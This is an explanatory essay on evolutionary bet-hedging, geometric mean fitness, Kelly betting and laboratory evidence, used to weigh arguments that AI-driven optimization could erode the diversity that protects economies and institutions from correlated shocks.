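# Bet-hedging and diversity as reasons to resist rapid centralized optimization by AI

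## What the argument claims and the concepts it needs

Bet-hedging, in evolutionary biology, is a strategy that lowers a lineage's average success per generation but makes that success vary less between generations, so the lineage grows faster in the long run. The standard example is an annual desert plant. If all its seeds germinate at the first rain, the plant leaves the most offspring in an ordinary year but none in a drought. If some seeds stay dormant in the soil, it leaves slightly fewer offspring in most years, but its line survives the drought. This is diversified bet-hedging, which produces a mix of forms suited to different conditions. Conservative bet-hedging produces one cautious form that does tolerably in all conditions, such as eggs of a single middling size. Populations also carry a lot of variation that did not evolve as bet-hedging. Biologists use the term standing variation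 for heritable differences already present when conditions change, whatever their cause, and these can save a population just as dormant seeds can.

Several writers have applied this kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence. They worry that AI systems will steer economies, institutions or public policy toward whatever scores best now, and so remove the variety that would have limited the damage from an unforeseen shock. They draw on finance, forestry and computer engineering as well as biology, and the ideas they borrow are often looser than bet-hedging in the strict sense.

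### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Conditions change in ways that nobody foresees.
2. Varied populations survive such changes better than uniform ones.
3. Optimization removes variety.
4. AI makes optimization faster, wider in its reach and more uniform.
5. Society should therefore slow AI-driven optimization, or disperse it among many decision-makers.

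Steps 1 to 4 are empirical claims, and each may hold in one field and fail in another. One of them is that AI makes things more uniform. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), a study of programming contests on the data-science site Kaggle, suggests that AI coding assistants are standardizing the style and implementation of code while people's higher-level approaches stay diverse. The author expects the result to depend on context, with approaches more likely to converge where people hand the whole problem-solving strategy to the AI.

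Unlike the earlier steps, step 5 rests on a value judgment about how much output to give up in ordinary years for protection in a rare bad year, and who should bear the loss. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi makes a fair comparison with car insurance in the essay *Efficiency vs. Resilience*. A policy is inefficient for its holder but offers resilience, and governments make it compulsory because many drivers would otherwise go without. A driver can use accident statistics to work out what the cover is worth on average, but not to decide how much risk he ought to tolerate. Step 5 also assumes that slowing or dispersing AI would preserve variety, a factual claim that could be false even if the first four steps were all true.

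### Early and recent statements

*A blindspot of AI ethics* (Loi and van der Plas, 2020) applies an early version of the argument directly to AI. It builds on anti-fragility, the essayist Nassim Taleb's word for gaining from disorder. Its main example is the restaurant trade. Most new restaurants soon close, and their owners were overconfident in opening them, but the trade keeps improving because the failures produce new dishes and reveal what diners want. A decision rule that backed only likely successes would spare owners these losses but deprive the trade of novelty. Loi and van der Plas worry about the consequences if most organizations, and perhaps their regulators, follow such rules.

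Three imagined cases illustrate the fear. In the first, a single man walks from the station to his office every day by the shortest route on Google Maps. He never takes the longer way past a music school, so he never decides to learn the guitar and never meets the woman he would have married at the local guitar shop. In the second, Alexander Fleming returns from his summer holiday and follows a recommendation system that picks the research question most likely to yield a paper in a high-impact journal. He has a student tidy the bench, never looks at what has happened to his bacterial cultures, and does not discover penicillin. In the third, a manager at the video-game company Atari interviews the young Steve Jobs and likes him, but turns him down because software trained on the personalities of past high achievers gives him its lowest score ever.

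These cases are weak evidence because they rely on hindsight. They include the successes of penicillin and Jobs but leave out the afternoons other scientists would have wasted on other spoiled dishes and the low-scoring applicants who would have been bad hires. Whether a society that follows predictions ends up poorer depends on how many such failures there would be, which Loi and van der Plas do not estimate. They also focus on lucky gains that society would miss, whereas the bet-hedging argument is mainly about harm that variety would limit. The two concerns overlap, since Loi and van der Plas do mention that unplanned diversity helps a society recover from a shock, but a reader could accept one and reject the other.

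Their paper is also not a case against AI as such. "The risk does not lie in the technology," they write; they attribute it to the incentives of shortsighted markets, combined with an ethics too focused on preventing harm. They point out that some machine-learning methods favor exploration, which means trying options that look worse now to learn whether they are better. Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that oversees the financial system as a whole, later took a similar view of finance. In *AI and systemic risk* (ESRB, 2025), they trace many of the dangers to the choices companies and societies make about how to deploy AI.

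In the same year, the COVID-19 pandemic prompted a parallel argument in computing. Vardi (2020), in *Efficiency vs. Resilience*, complained that computer scientists judge an algorithm almost entirely by its efficiency and neglect its ability to cope with disruption. He noted that simulated annealing, a search method that improves one solution through many small changes, generally beats genetic algorithms, which imitate sexual reproduction, yet animals reproduce sexually. He cites Adi Livnat and Christos Papadimitriou's explanation that sex favors genes that work well alongside many different other genes, which makes a species more adaptable when its environment changes. Vardi does not mention AI systems that steer an economy, so his essay supports the general trade-off but not its application to AI.

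*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) supplies that step by arguing that civilization is resilient because its many peoples, institutions and ways of doing things fail for unrelated reasons. As people hand more decisions to a few broadly similar AI models, the paper argues, mistakes that once varied from person to person are replaced by mistakes the models share. It cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the enterprise market for access to large language models by late 2025. It also concedes that AI can widen a society's options. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, made new kinds of medical research possible, and AI models let people who cannot program write software. *Culture in the Code* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about the risks of uniformity by analogy with scientific forestry, in which managers planted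 single-species forests that proved more vulnerable to disease and storms.

### Fitness, optimization, robustness and diversity

In its simplest sense, fitness is the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect to produce in one generation. In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) distinguish short-term values like this one, which a modeler assigns to each type of organism, from the long-term outcomes the modeler then derives, such as the chance that a rare type will spread. Bet-hedging depends on this distinction, because the type with the most expected offspring this year may not be the type that persists. Where conditions fluctuate, biologists use geometric mean fitness, the constant growth factor that would give the same long-run result as the varying factors multiplied together. Companies and ministries have no offspring,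 so anyone who applies the argument to them has to say what stands in for fitness (profit, crop yield, a test score) and what would count as extinction.

Optimization is the search for whichever option scores highest on a given measure. This definition doesn't specify what the measure includes or how far into the future it extends, and whether optimization removes variety depends heavily on both. *Efficiency vs. Resilience* describes the conflict between efficiency and resilience as one between short-term and long-term optimization. The desert plant's dormant seeds maximize long-run growth, so selection can itself produce variety. An optimizer removes variety when its measure omits the conditions in which that variety would be beneficial.

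In practice, measures often omit them. The ESRB describes AI as constrained by history, because it learns from past data, which include few or no examples of the rarest events. The same advisers add that AI may help people work through scenarios and estimate the odds of extreme events, so it could also have the opposite effect. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, a specialist in food and water security warned farmers against becoming "over-reliant on any one technique or technology". This is one expert's opinion about agriculture, but it describes the mechanism well. Each switch to the best current technique makes sense on its own, but together the switches eliminate the alternatives.

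Loi and van der Plas define a robust system as one that stays relatively unaffected by extreme swings in its surroundings and tends to return to its initial state. An anti-fragile system benefits from such swings. Machine-learning researchers use "robust" more narrowly, for a model that copes with errors in its training data and performs well on unseen test data. Robustness in the narrow sense does not guarantee robustness in the broad sense. A hospital network could install a diagnostic model that passes every such test, abandon its other ways of making diagnoses, and have no alternative when the model fails on a new disease.

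van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, divides diversity into three components that can change independently. They are the number of types, how evenly a population is spread across them, and how much the types differ from one another. If a country had two hundred tutoring apps with similar market shares, all running on one language model, it would score high on number and evenness but very low on difference, and a flaw in the model would reach every pupil. The 88% market share that Chin and colleagues cite concerns the evenness of supply. The argument depends on how often the three companies' models make the same mistake, which market share does not measure.

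### Speed, centralization and uniformity

Writers on AI and diversity often treat speed, centralization and uniformity as the same thing. Speed is how quickly decisions respond to new information, or how quickly one practice displaces its rivals. Centralization is how few decision-makers there are, and uniformity is how similar their decisions are. The ESRB lists the three as separate features of AI. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, likewise give speed and common data as separate reasons AI could make crises faster and more severe.

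Uniformity can arise without a center. The ESRB observes that finance professionals learn the same theory from the same textbooks and that risk managers everywhere strive for best practice, so their assessments tend to move together when news arrives. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates how AI could strengthen this tendency. Each simulated researcher may ask an AI tool for advice, and the tool returns the method of whichever researcher is currently doing best. Everyone who follows the advice adopts the same method, although each researcher decides alone. The simulation tracks how much the researchers' methods differ in each round, which shows how long a community stays diverse before it converges. One could object that a single tool advising everyone is itself a kind of center, which makes the textbooks a clearer example of uniformity without one.

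A single decision-maker can also keep variety on purpose, as the manager of a diversified investment fund does. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example in AI. Several copies of a language model answer a question, then revise their answers after reading one another's. Between rounds a filter, itself a language model, passes on only the answers that disagree most with each other and with the majority. Across six sets of test questions, this raised average accuracy over ordinary debate by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points for all four models tested. The models were small, and a debate is very different from an economy, but the filter is a central component designed solely to preserve disagreement. A central optimizer is a single decision-maker, human or AI, that chooses for a whole economy, institution or policy area by one measure of success. It could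 also preserve variety if that measure rewarded doing so.

Speed can vary independently of both. Many different trading programs can act within milliseconds, and a whole profession can drift slowly into the same habits. Speed is dangerous because it leaves less time to notice an error before everyone has acted on it. The ESRB gives the example of flash crashes, which are sudden falls in market prices set off by high-speed trading. These have done limited damage so far, because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered, but AI could spread such rapid reactions to other parts of finance.

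These differences matter for step 5. Slowing AI down gives more time to correct mistakes, though everyone may still end up doing the same thing. Spreading decisions across a hundred firms adds decision-makers, but if they all consult the same model, the result is still algorithmic monoculture, in which one algorithm makes all decisions of a given kind.

### How much protection numbers give

A standard formula shows how much uniformity costs. Take N parts, which could be farms, banks or forecasts, and suppose that the outcome of each one varies equally, with standard deviation σ (roughly, its typical distance from its average). Let ρ be the average correlation between any two of them: 0 if they vary independently, 1 if they rise and fall in lockstep. The variance of their average, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

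(1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

*Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) proves the formula by starting with the variance of the sum of the parts, which contains N variances of σ² each and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ² each. Averaging divides the sum by N and therefore its variance by N², which gives (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ² after rearranging. The first term shrinks as parts are added. This is the portfolio effect, the steadiness a total gains when its parts do not rise and fall together. The second term does not contain N, so adding parts cannot reduce it.

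With N = 100 and σ = 1, the average of independent parts has a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a tenth of a single part's. If the correlation between any two parts is a modest 0.3, the variance is 0.007 + 0.3 = 0.307 and the standard deviation is about 0.55, more than five times as high as with independent parts. The table gives the standard deviation of the average for other cases.

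| Number of parts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Nguyen and colleagues express the same result as an effective number of independent parts, N/(1 + (N−1)ρ). A hundred parts with a correlation of 0.3 steady the average about as much as 3.3 independent ones, and ten thousand parts with a correlation of 0.1 do about as well as ten independent ones. Adding more parts therefore gives little protection by itself, and a policy that adds AI providers without making their errors less alike would soon stop helping.

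The formula treats ρ as fixed, but correlations often rise in a crisis. National stock markets, for instance, tend to move together more closely under stress, so using an estimate of ρ from calm years overstates the protection. The formula also describes an average, which suits a food supply or a bank's loan book better than it suits survival or discovery. A plant line that needs one batch of seeds to survive, or a science that needs one discovery like penicillin, depends on its most successful part. Correlation still hurts in these cases because parts that move together offer fewer separate chances, but the variance of the average doesn't measure how much it hurts.

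## Theory: when giving up average growth pays in the long run

Populations grow by multiplication. If a population starts with N₀ members and changes by a factor f₁ in the first generation, f₂ in the second and so on, then after t generations its size is

N = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₜ × N₀

The geometric mean fitness, G, is the t-th root of the product of the f's. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

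ln G = (ln f₁ + ln f₂ + … + ln fₜ) / t

If conditions vary randomly and independently from year to year, this average converges to the expected value of ln f over many generations. A population whose expected log growth is below zero almost certainly dies out eventually, even if its arithmetic mean fitness is above one.

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with an example from the biologists Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen. Each year a population has a 90% chance of growing by a factor of 1.1 and a 10% chance of shrinking to 0.3 of its size. The arithmetic mean is 1.02, so the expected size rises by 2% a year. The geometric mean is 0.966, so a typical population shrinks by 3.4% a year. Over a century the expected size increases about sevenfold, while the typical population falls to 3% of where it began. About one population in five has seven or fewer bad years and ends the century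 larger than it started, and the luckiest of these grow so large that they raise the average.

Okabe and Yoshimura (2022), in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, justify the geometric mean by probability, since the share of populations that follow it approaches 100% as time passes. They warn against the common shortcut of justifying it by multiplication alone, because the expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their arithmetic means.

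A short derivation shows what variation costs. Write each factor as its arithmetic mean μ plus a deviation δ. For small deviations,

ln f ≈ ln μ + δ/μ − δ²/(2μ²)

The deviations average zero and their squares average the variance σ², so

ln G ≈ ln μ − σ²/(2μ²)

Long-run log growth is roughly the log of the mean growth factor, minus the variance divided by twice the squared mean. Equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out, so a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original. A type with a lower mean can therefore grow faster in the long run if its variance is low enough.

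The approximation is poor for large shocks. In Lewontin and Cohen's example, it gives a decline of 0.8% a year when the true figure is 3.4%, because a fall to 0.3 is far from the mean. The argument about AI mostly concerns large shocks, which require using the logarithms themselves. A single generation with a factor of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever happens in the others.

### Cohen's seed model

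Biologists first used this reasoning to explain why some plants leave part of their seed in the ground. Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, modeled an annual plant whose seeds either germinate, and yield new seeds in numbers that depend on the year, or lie dormant in the soil, where some of them decay. Let g be the fraction that germinates each year, d the fraction of dormant seeds that dies, and Y the yield per germinating seed. The number of seeds then changes each year by the factor

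f = (1 − g)(1 − d) + gY

The weather determines Y, but selection can change g, and Cohen derived the value of g that maximizes long-term growth. Rees (1994) explains why the best value is between the extremes. A plant with no dormancy goes extinct in the first year that reproduction fails completely, and a plant whose seeds never germinate goes extinct because its seeds slowly die.

Suppose four years in five are good. Each germinating seed yields five seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and 10% of dormant seeds die every year. If every seed germinates, the arithmetic mean of the yearly growth factor is 4.0 and the geometric mean is zero. Expected log growth is highest when 76% of the seeds germinate. The arithmetic mean is then 3.24, about a fifth lower, but the geometric mean is 2.24. No real population could more than double every year for long, but the model leaves out crowding.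 As yields in good years rise, the best germination fraction approaches 80%, the chance of a good year.

Cohen assumed that the seed bank already existed, so his calculation doesn't show how a rare dormant type could spread among plants without dormancy. Etheridge and de Oliveira Madeira (2026), in *How seed banks evolve in plants*, studied this in finite populations, where chance alone can eliminate a type. Their mutant plants produce as many seeds as ordinary ones, but the seeds germinate over several generations. The mutation is less likely than a neutral one to take over a population of constant or growing size, but more likely to take over a declining one. One plausible reason is that dormant seeds come from an earlier, larger generation and so make up a bigger share of a shrinking one. Yearly swings in seed output can also favor dormancy for some patterns of germination timing.

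This somewhat supports the worry that long calm periods erode protection, but the erosion is weak in Etheridge and de Oliveira Madeira's model. In constant conditions, the dormant type's chance of taking over is of the same order of magnitude as a neutral type's, and a population of mostly dormant types is unlikely to lose the trait. A trait that directly lowers fitness would presumably disappear faster.

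### A worked example

*Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited* (Philippi and Seger, 1989) used an example that biologists still argue about. Half of all years are dry and half wet, in random order. Type A does best in dry years and type B in wet ones, and neither can tell which is coming. A mixed type produces A-form and B-form offspring in equal numbers. *Bet-hedging* (Starrfelt and Kokko, 2012) also includes a generalist, which does tolerably in both kinds of year.

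| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Even mix | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |

B has the highest arithmetic mean, but the even mix has the highest geometric mean. Over 20 generations with ten years of each kind, B shrinks to 0.0060 (0.6^10) of its starting size and the mix to 0.0102 (0.632^10). If they started equal, the mix is now about 1.7 times as large. The generalist, a conservative bet-hedger, also outgrows both specialists in the long run, even though it has the lowest arithmetic mean. The best possible mix has 44% A-forms, but it is only slightly better than the even one.

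These factors are relative. Taken literally, they would mean that every type shrinks to nothing. Starrfelt and Kokko treat them as scaled by some constant. If the constant is 100, an A plant leaves 100 seeds in a dry year and 58 in a wet one. Scaling multiplies every geometric mean by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change.

The mix is also far from certain to lead after 20 generations. If 11 of the 20 years happen to be wet, B finishes very slightly ahead, so the mix has only about a 59% chance of leading. The geometric means differ by just 0.02, and luck can obscure an advantage that small for a very long time. The mix's chance of leading reaches 95% only after roughly 275 generations.

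Starrfelt and Kokko's version of the approximation shows how the mix gains its steadiness:

G ≈ μ − ρσ²/(2μ)

Here σ² is the variance in one individual's success, and ρ is the correlation between two individuals of the same type, which plays the same role as the correlation in the portfolio formula. Conservative bet-hedging lowers σ², diversified bet-hedging lowers ρ, and a strategy can do some of both. For type B, σ² is 0.040 and ρ is 1, because all B plants do well or badly in the same years. For the even mix, σ² is slightly higher, at 0.042, but ρ is almost zero. The mix makes the lineage steadier, but a single plant from it is no safer than a B plant. An economy could likewise have a steady total and a high rate of failure among its members, as in the restaurant trade that Loi and van der Plas describe.

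### When hedging pays

Hedging is worth the lower average growth only if relatives share the same shock. Suppose rain in the example were patchy, so that every year half of each type's seeds fell on dry ground and half on wet. B would then have a factor of 0.80 every year and would beat the mix's 0.795. Starrfelt and Kokko make the same point with nests that flood independently half the time. A mother who lays two eggs in one nest has two offspring or none, while a mother who uses two nests often has one. The average is one offspring either way. In a large population the lucky and unlucky nests cancel out, so even a little extra effort to build a second nest would outweigh the benefit of spreading the eggs.

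By the same logic, mistakes that strike firms or hospitals one at a time give a whole society little reason to give up average growth for variety, because they already average out across many firms or hospitals. Shocks that hit everyone at once give it a much stronger reason. If Chin and colleagues are right that shared AI models replace people's separate mistakes with common ones, AI would turn risks that average out into risks that call for hedging.

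Hedging is also less useful when a reliable cue predicts future conditions. Organisms can then rely on plasticity, the ability to develop or behave differently in response to conditions. A plant that could always detect in advance whether the year would be dry, and take the right form with no fitness penalty, would have a factor of 1.0 every year and do better than every type in the table. *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist* extends Cohen's seed model to organisms that receive partial information.

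The more damage a mistake does, the more accurate the cue has to be. Suppose all plants of a type follow the same cue. With the factors in the table, the cue needs to be right only about 57% of the time for the plastic type to outgrow the even mix. If the wrong form left almost nothing, say a factor of 0.01, the cue would have to be right about 85% of the time. So if AI improves forecasts, it weakens the case for hedging only against the shocks it can forecast, and weakens it most where a wrong forecast does little damage.

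Plasticity (learning and adapting) can use a lot of energy and give limited protection against sudden changes, as Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*. They also distinguish hedging from adaptive tracking, in which selection shifts the frequencies of heritable variants as conditions change. Tracking takes several generations, so when conditions change about once in a lifetime, it lags behind and random, non-heritable variation can do better.

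Hedging is also favored only when fluctuations are neither too fast nor too small. In Maloney and colleagues' simulations, very rapid fluctuations average out within an animal's life, and the best strategy is for every individual to match the average conditions. Small fluctuations also favor little hedging. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) gives a threshold from earlier theory. It applies when success falls off along a bell curve as a trait, such as flowering date, departs from the year's best value. Diversifying is then beneficial only if the year-to-year variance of the best value exceeds the squared width of the curve. If plants tolerate an error of about ten days and the best date typically shifts by five, they should all aim for the average date.

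Haaland and colleagues also separate bet-hedging from ordinary insurance. A small bird in winter needs to be light enough to escape hawks but fat enough to survive the night. Starving is worse than being a little slow, so the bird insures itself by storing more fat than it needs on a typical night. This raises its average success, so it isn't bet-hedging, which by definition lowers the average. A system that maximized the plain average would build the same reserve, as long as it took the bad nights into account. Many precautions people want from institutions, such as spare hospital beds, may be insurance of this kind.

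### Kelly betting and Samuelson's objection

Gamblers face the same mathematics. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly asked how much of his money a gambler with favorable odds should stake on each of a long series of bets. Levien, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Non-genetic variability*, work through a simple case. A win doubles the stake, a loss forfeits it, and the chance of winning, p, is above one half. Staking everything each time maximizes expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 2p per bet, but the gambler is almost certain to go broke. If he stakes a fraction q of his money instead, his long-run log growth per bet is

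p ln(1 + q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 2p − 1. With a 60% chance of winning, he should stake 20% of his money. His typical wealth then grows by about 2% per bet, while his expected wealth grows by 4%. At a stake of 40%, expected wealth grows by 8% per bet and typical wealth slowly shrinks.

The correspondence with biology is exact in one case. Kelly also considered a gambler who divides all his money among the horses in a race, and showed that the best share for each horse equals its chance of winning, regardless of the odds. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) shows that a model of growing cells reduces to Kelly's when only one form can grow in each environment. Maloney and colleagues derive a similar rule for animals that die unless their behavior matches the environment, in which the share of the population that switches behavior should equal the chance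 that the environment switches. Where the wrong form still reproduces somewhat, as in the two-year example, matching shares to probabilities is no longer best in general.

The economist Paul Samuelson argued that none of this establishes what people ought to do. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson 2011, reprinted after his death), he concedes that someone who maximizes expected log wealth will almost surely end up richer than someone who follows Samuelson's own taste for risk, but he denies that this is a reason to change one's taste. In his earlier essay *Risk and Uncertainty*, which concerns bets whose gains and losses add rather than multiply, he observes that a near-certain gain is still not certain and that the improbable loss will be very large if it comes.

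In the same 60% gamble, someone who values wealth by its logarithm, the Kelly gambler, should stake 20% of it. Someone who values wealth by its square root, and so minds losses less, should stake 38%. A more cautious person, who values wealth W at −1/W, should stake 10%. Each stake is best for the person making it, however many bets remain. The Kelly gambler will very probably finish richer than the other two, but the cautious gambler cares more about unlucky sequences and the bold one about very lucky ones.

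Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the Kelly strategy because it maximizes median wealth and minimizes the time needed to reach large goals. Ziemba also concedes that it can call for extremely large bets when short-term prospects look good. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) argues that the logarithm is a measure of how fast one person's wealth grows over time, rather than a preference. This growth rate differs from the average over many imaginary people. A person or civilization has only one history, so this is a good reason for them to pay attention to log growth. It doesn't refute Samuelson, because people can know their growth rate and still care about other features of the outcome.

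Samuelson's point seems right for the argument about AI. Under selection, types with lower geometric means tend to become rare regardless of anyone's preferences, but a society has to choose for itself how much output to give up for safety. The geometric mean can inform that choice if losses compound, as when a drought destroys next year's seed or a banking crisis destroys the capital for later lending. If a bad year doesn't reduce what the next year starts with, the yearly results add up, and the arithmetic mean may be the better guide to the total.

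The long-run advantage may also take longer to appear than a gambler or a society can wait. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the geometric-mean strategy can take a very long time to pull ahead in risky settings, such as many business ventures, while a moderate number of plays can be enough when risk is low. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, point out that gamblers often stake less than Kelly's fraction because staking the full amount exposes them to enormous temporary losses. A small population can go extinct during such a loss. Even so, in their model of two lineages competing to outgrow each other without dying out, both do best to follow the log-optimal strategy over short horizons as well as long ones, provided the risk of extinction is low.

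### Growth is not survival

The strategy with the fastest long-run growth isn't always the one most likely to survive. Okabe and Yoshimura look for the strategy that minimizes the chance of falling below some small size after a long time. That strategy maximizes the mean of log growth divided by its standard deviation. In the 60% gamble this means staking nothing, because a gambler who doesn't bet can't go broke. They also consider a butterfly that can lay her eggs in a rich habitat, where grazing cattle destroy nearly all of them one year in three, or in a poor but safe habitat. She should lay 62% of her eggs in the risky habitat to maximize growth, but only 41% to maximize long-term survival.

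In these cases, maximizing the chance of survival requires more caution than maximizing the geometric mean, but in others it can require less. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) simulated three populations that began with 100 individuals and had the same geometric mean, 0.775. Their yearly factors alternated at random between 0.8 and 0.75, between 0.6 and 1.0, or between 0.5 and 1.2. After about 15 generations, the most variable population was the most likely to be still alive. The ratio of mean to standard deviation explains why. Variation is the main threat to survival when average log growth is positive, but when it is negative, as it is here, a steady population will die out and a variable one may last longer through a run of good years.

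Okabe and colleagues then reran Philippi and Seger's example. Until about generation 30, the even mix was more likely to survive than B, but after generation 40, B was more likely to survive. They conclude that the best strategy depends on the time horizon, and that bet-hedging has no long-term survival advantage in this example.

The first conclusion is sound, but the second is weaker than it may appear. The simulation uses the relative factors as if they were absolute, so every population is heading for extinction. By generation 40, the expected size of a population that began with 100 members is about 0.01, so at most about one in a hundred populations is left. Okabe and colleagues needed a million runs to detect the difference and describe it as extremely small. In another of their examples, parents divide their offspring between a safe habitat, where numbers fall by 2% a year, and a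 better one with occasional catastrophes. In this case, dividing the offspring does improve long-term survival. The best share for the risky habitat is roughly 80%, though the exact figure depends on the time horizon. Geometric mean fitness is still a useful guide, but anyone who cares about survival should calculate it directly and specify the period.

Skewed payoffs can also favor more variation. In *Navigating Uncertainty*, Calvo, Muñoz and Galla (2024) study when a single mutant can take over a population of residents whose payoff never changes. A payoff is an immediate benefit, which the model converts into a chance of reproducing. If conditions change quickly and the good state is the common one, a mutant can improve its chances by doing better in good times and much worse in bad times, even if its average payoff falls. If the bad state is the common one, caution helps instead. The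 reason appears to be the S-shaped curve that converts payoffs into reproduction. Once the payoff in bad times is low enough, lowering it further barely reduces the mutant's chance of reproducing. When conditions change quickly, only the mutant's average fitness matters, not how much its fitness varies.

Gamblers can also win when the environment changes slowly. If conditions switch about once every ten generations, a specialist with a below-average payoff can take over the whole population during one long favorable spell. Both results suggest that competition may not preserve caution. An economy with rare crises has mostly good years, and limited liability caps an owner's losses much as the curve caps the mutant's. Firms that ignore the risk of a crisis could therefore displace careful ones, with or without AI.

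### Limits of the analogy

Bet-hedging is a form of optimization. Selection in the two-year example moves the population toward 44% A-forms because that share maximizes the geometric mean. A central optimizer maximizing the same measure could choose that share immediately. The theory therefore doesn't show that optimizing more slowly, or with more decision-makers, would be better.

A stronger reason for caution is that the right quantity depends on odds that somebody has to estimate. If Cohen's seeds face a crop failure one year in five, but a planner believes failures come one year in twenty, the planner would have 94% of the seeds germinate instead of 76%. The geometric mean would fall from 2.24 to 1.95, which over 20 generations would leave a typical population about one sixteenth as large as it could have been. A planner whose records contained no failures would have every seed germinate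 and would lose everything in the first bad year. Tal and Tran describe the same problem among investors, who estimate the odds from past data and often bet too much as a result. Several planners with different estimates might avoid a shared error, but that argument is about ignorance and disagreement and doesn't follow from the mathematics of bet-hedging.

Evolution has no foresight either. Selection can adjust the share of dormant seeds to droughts because past droughts killed the descendants of plants whose seeds germinated too freely. It cannot prepare a lineage, except by accident, for a disease or a chemical that none of its ancestors met. *The continuity of microevolution and macroevolution*, by Simons, extends the logic of hedging to much rarer and more severe events, including mass extinctions, and argues that the same principle operates at every time scale. If so, surviving lineages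 may carry protection against disasters that come once in many millions of years. But that protection would have been selected by past disasters, and would help against a new one only to the extent that it resembled them.

Populations depend on standing variation to survive truly new shocks. Geometric means can't determine how much variation to keep, because nobody can assign odds to a shock that nobody has imagined, but the amount still matters. If each of 100 variants had an independent 1% chance of tolerating some unforeseen shock, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would tolerate it. That chance would fall to about 10% if a breeder or planner kept only the ten variants that did best in past years, and results in ordinary years would not reveal the loss.

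## Experiments and field studies of living populations

Many organisms vary in ways that look like bet-hedging, but this is hard to prove. A biologist has to measure both the harm and the benefit of the variation, and the benefit may take many generations to appear. In 2011 Andrew Simons proposed six grades of evidence, each more convincing than the last. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* (Krams, Krama and colleagues, 2021) lists them roughly as follows.

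1. Researchers describe a trait that could be a hedge, such as delayed germination.
2. They measure how much the relevant conditions vary.
3. They show that genotypes differ in how variable they are, or find a genetic mechanism behind the variation.
4. They show that the different forms differ in survival or reproduction.
5. They show by experiment that hedging raises geometric mean fitness when conditions fluctuate.
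6. They show that the amount of hedging matches the amount that theory predicts.

Simons applied his grades to more than 100 studies of candidate cases. *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* (Levy, Ziv and Siegal, 2012) reports that only four met his most stringent criteria. The mathematics of bet-hedging is therefore much better established than the claim that any particular organism does it.

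One reason for the low count is that variation may be mere noise. Genetically identical cells in the same flask differ partly because each contains only a few copies of some molecules, and the number varies by chance. Viney and Reece (2013), in *Adaptive noise*, argue that such differences can be useful, harmful or neutral. Precise control uses resources, so some noise may persist only because removing it would take more resources than the benefit justifies. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, essential genes are less noisy than others, which suggests that selection suppresses noise where it is harmful. In yeast, a strain with noisier gene activity did better than a steadier one at high concentrations of an antibiotic, but not at low ones. Some of the variety among hospitals or firms may likewise be error, which an optimizer could remove without making anyone less safe.

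### Laboratory populations

The most direct evidence that hedging can evolve comes from bacteria. Beaumont and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, alternated populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* between shaken and still broth. They founded each new population from a colony that looked different from its predecessor, so a lineage could continue only by producing a different form. At first all twelve replicate lines did this by mutation. In two of them, a type then evolved that switched at random between colony forms, so some of its descendants already had the form the next move required. One of these types carried nine mutations its ancestor lacked. The last caused the switching, but whether it was beneficial depended on the earlier ones.

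Beaumont and colleagues watched selection produce the trait under known conditions, so their experiment is close to grade 5. It is also artificial, because they rewarded novelty itself, which few natural environments do. Even with that reward, ten of the twelve lines did not evolve random switching. A population may well live in an environment that favors hedging and never acquire the mutations for it.

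Levy and colleagues looked for bet-hedging in yeast that had not been selected for it. They grew about 100,000 tiny colonies, each from a single cell of a clone, in rich, unstressful conditions and photographed them every hour. Depending on the strain, between 1.3% and 10% of the colonies grew at less than half the median rate. They then heated colonies to 60 °C for 70 minutes, which killed most of the cells. The slower a colony had been growing, the more likely it was to contain a survivor, and the survivors produced fast-growing descendants. Tsl1, a protein that helps yeast make the protective sugar trehalose, was more abundant in slow-growing cells and contributed to their survival.

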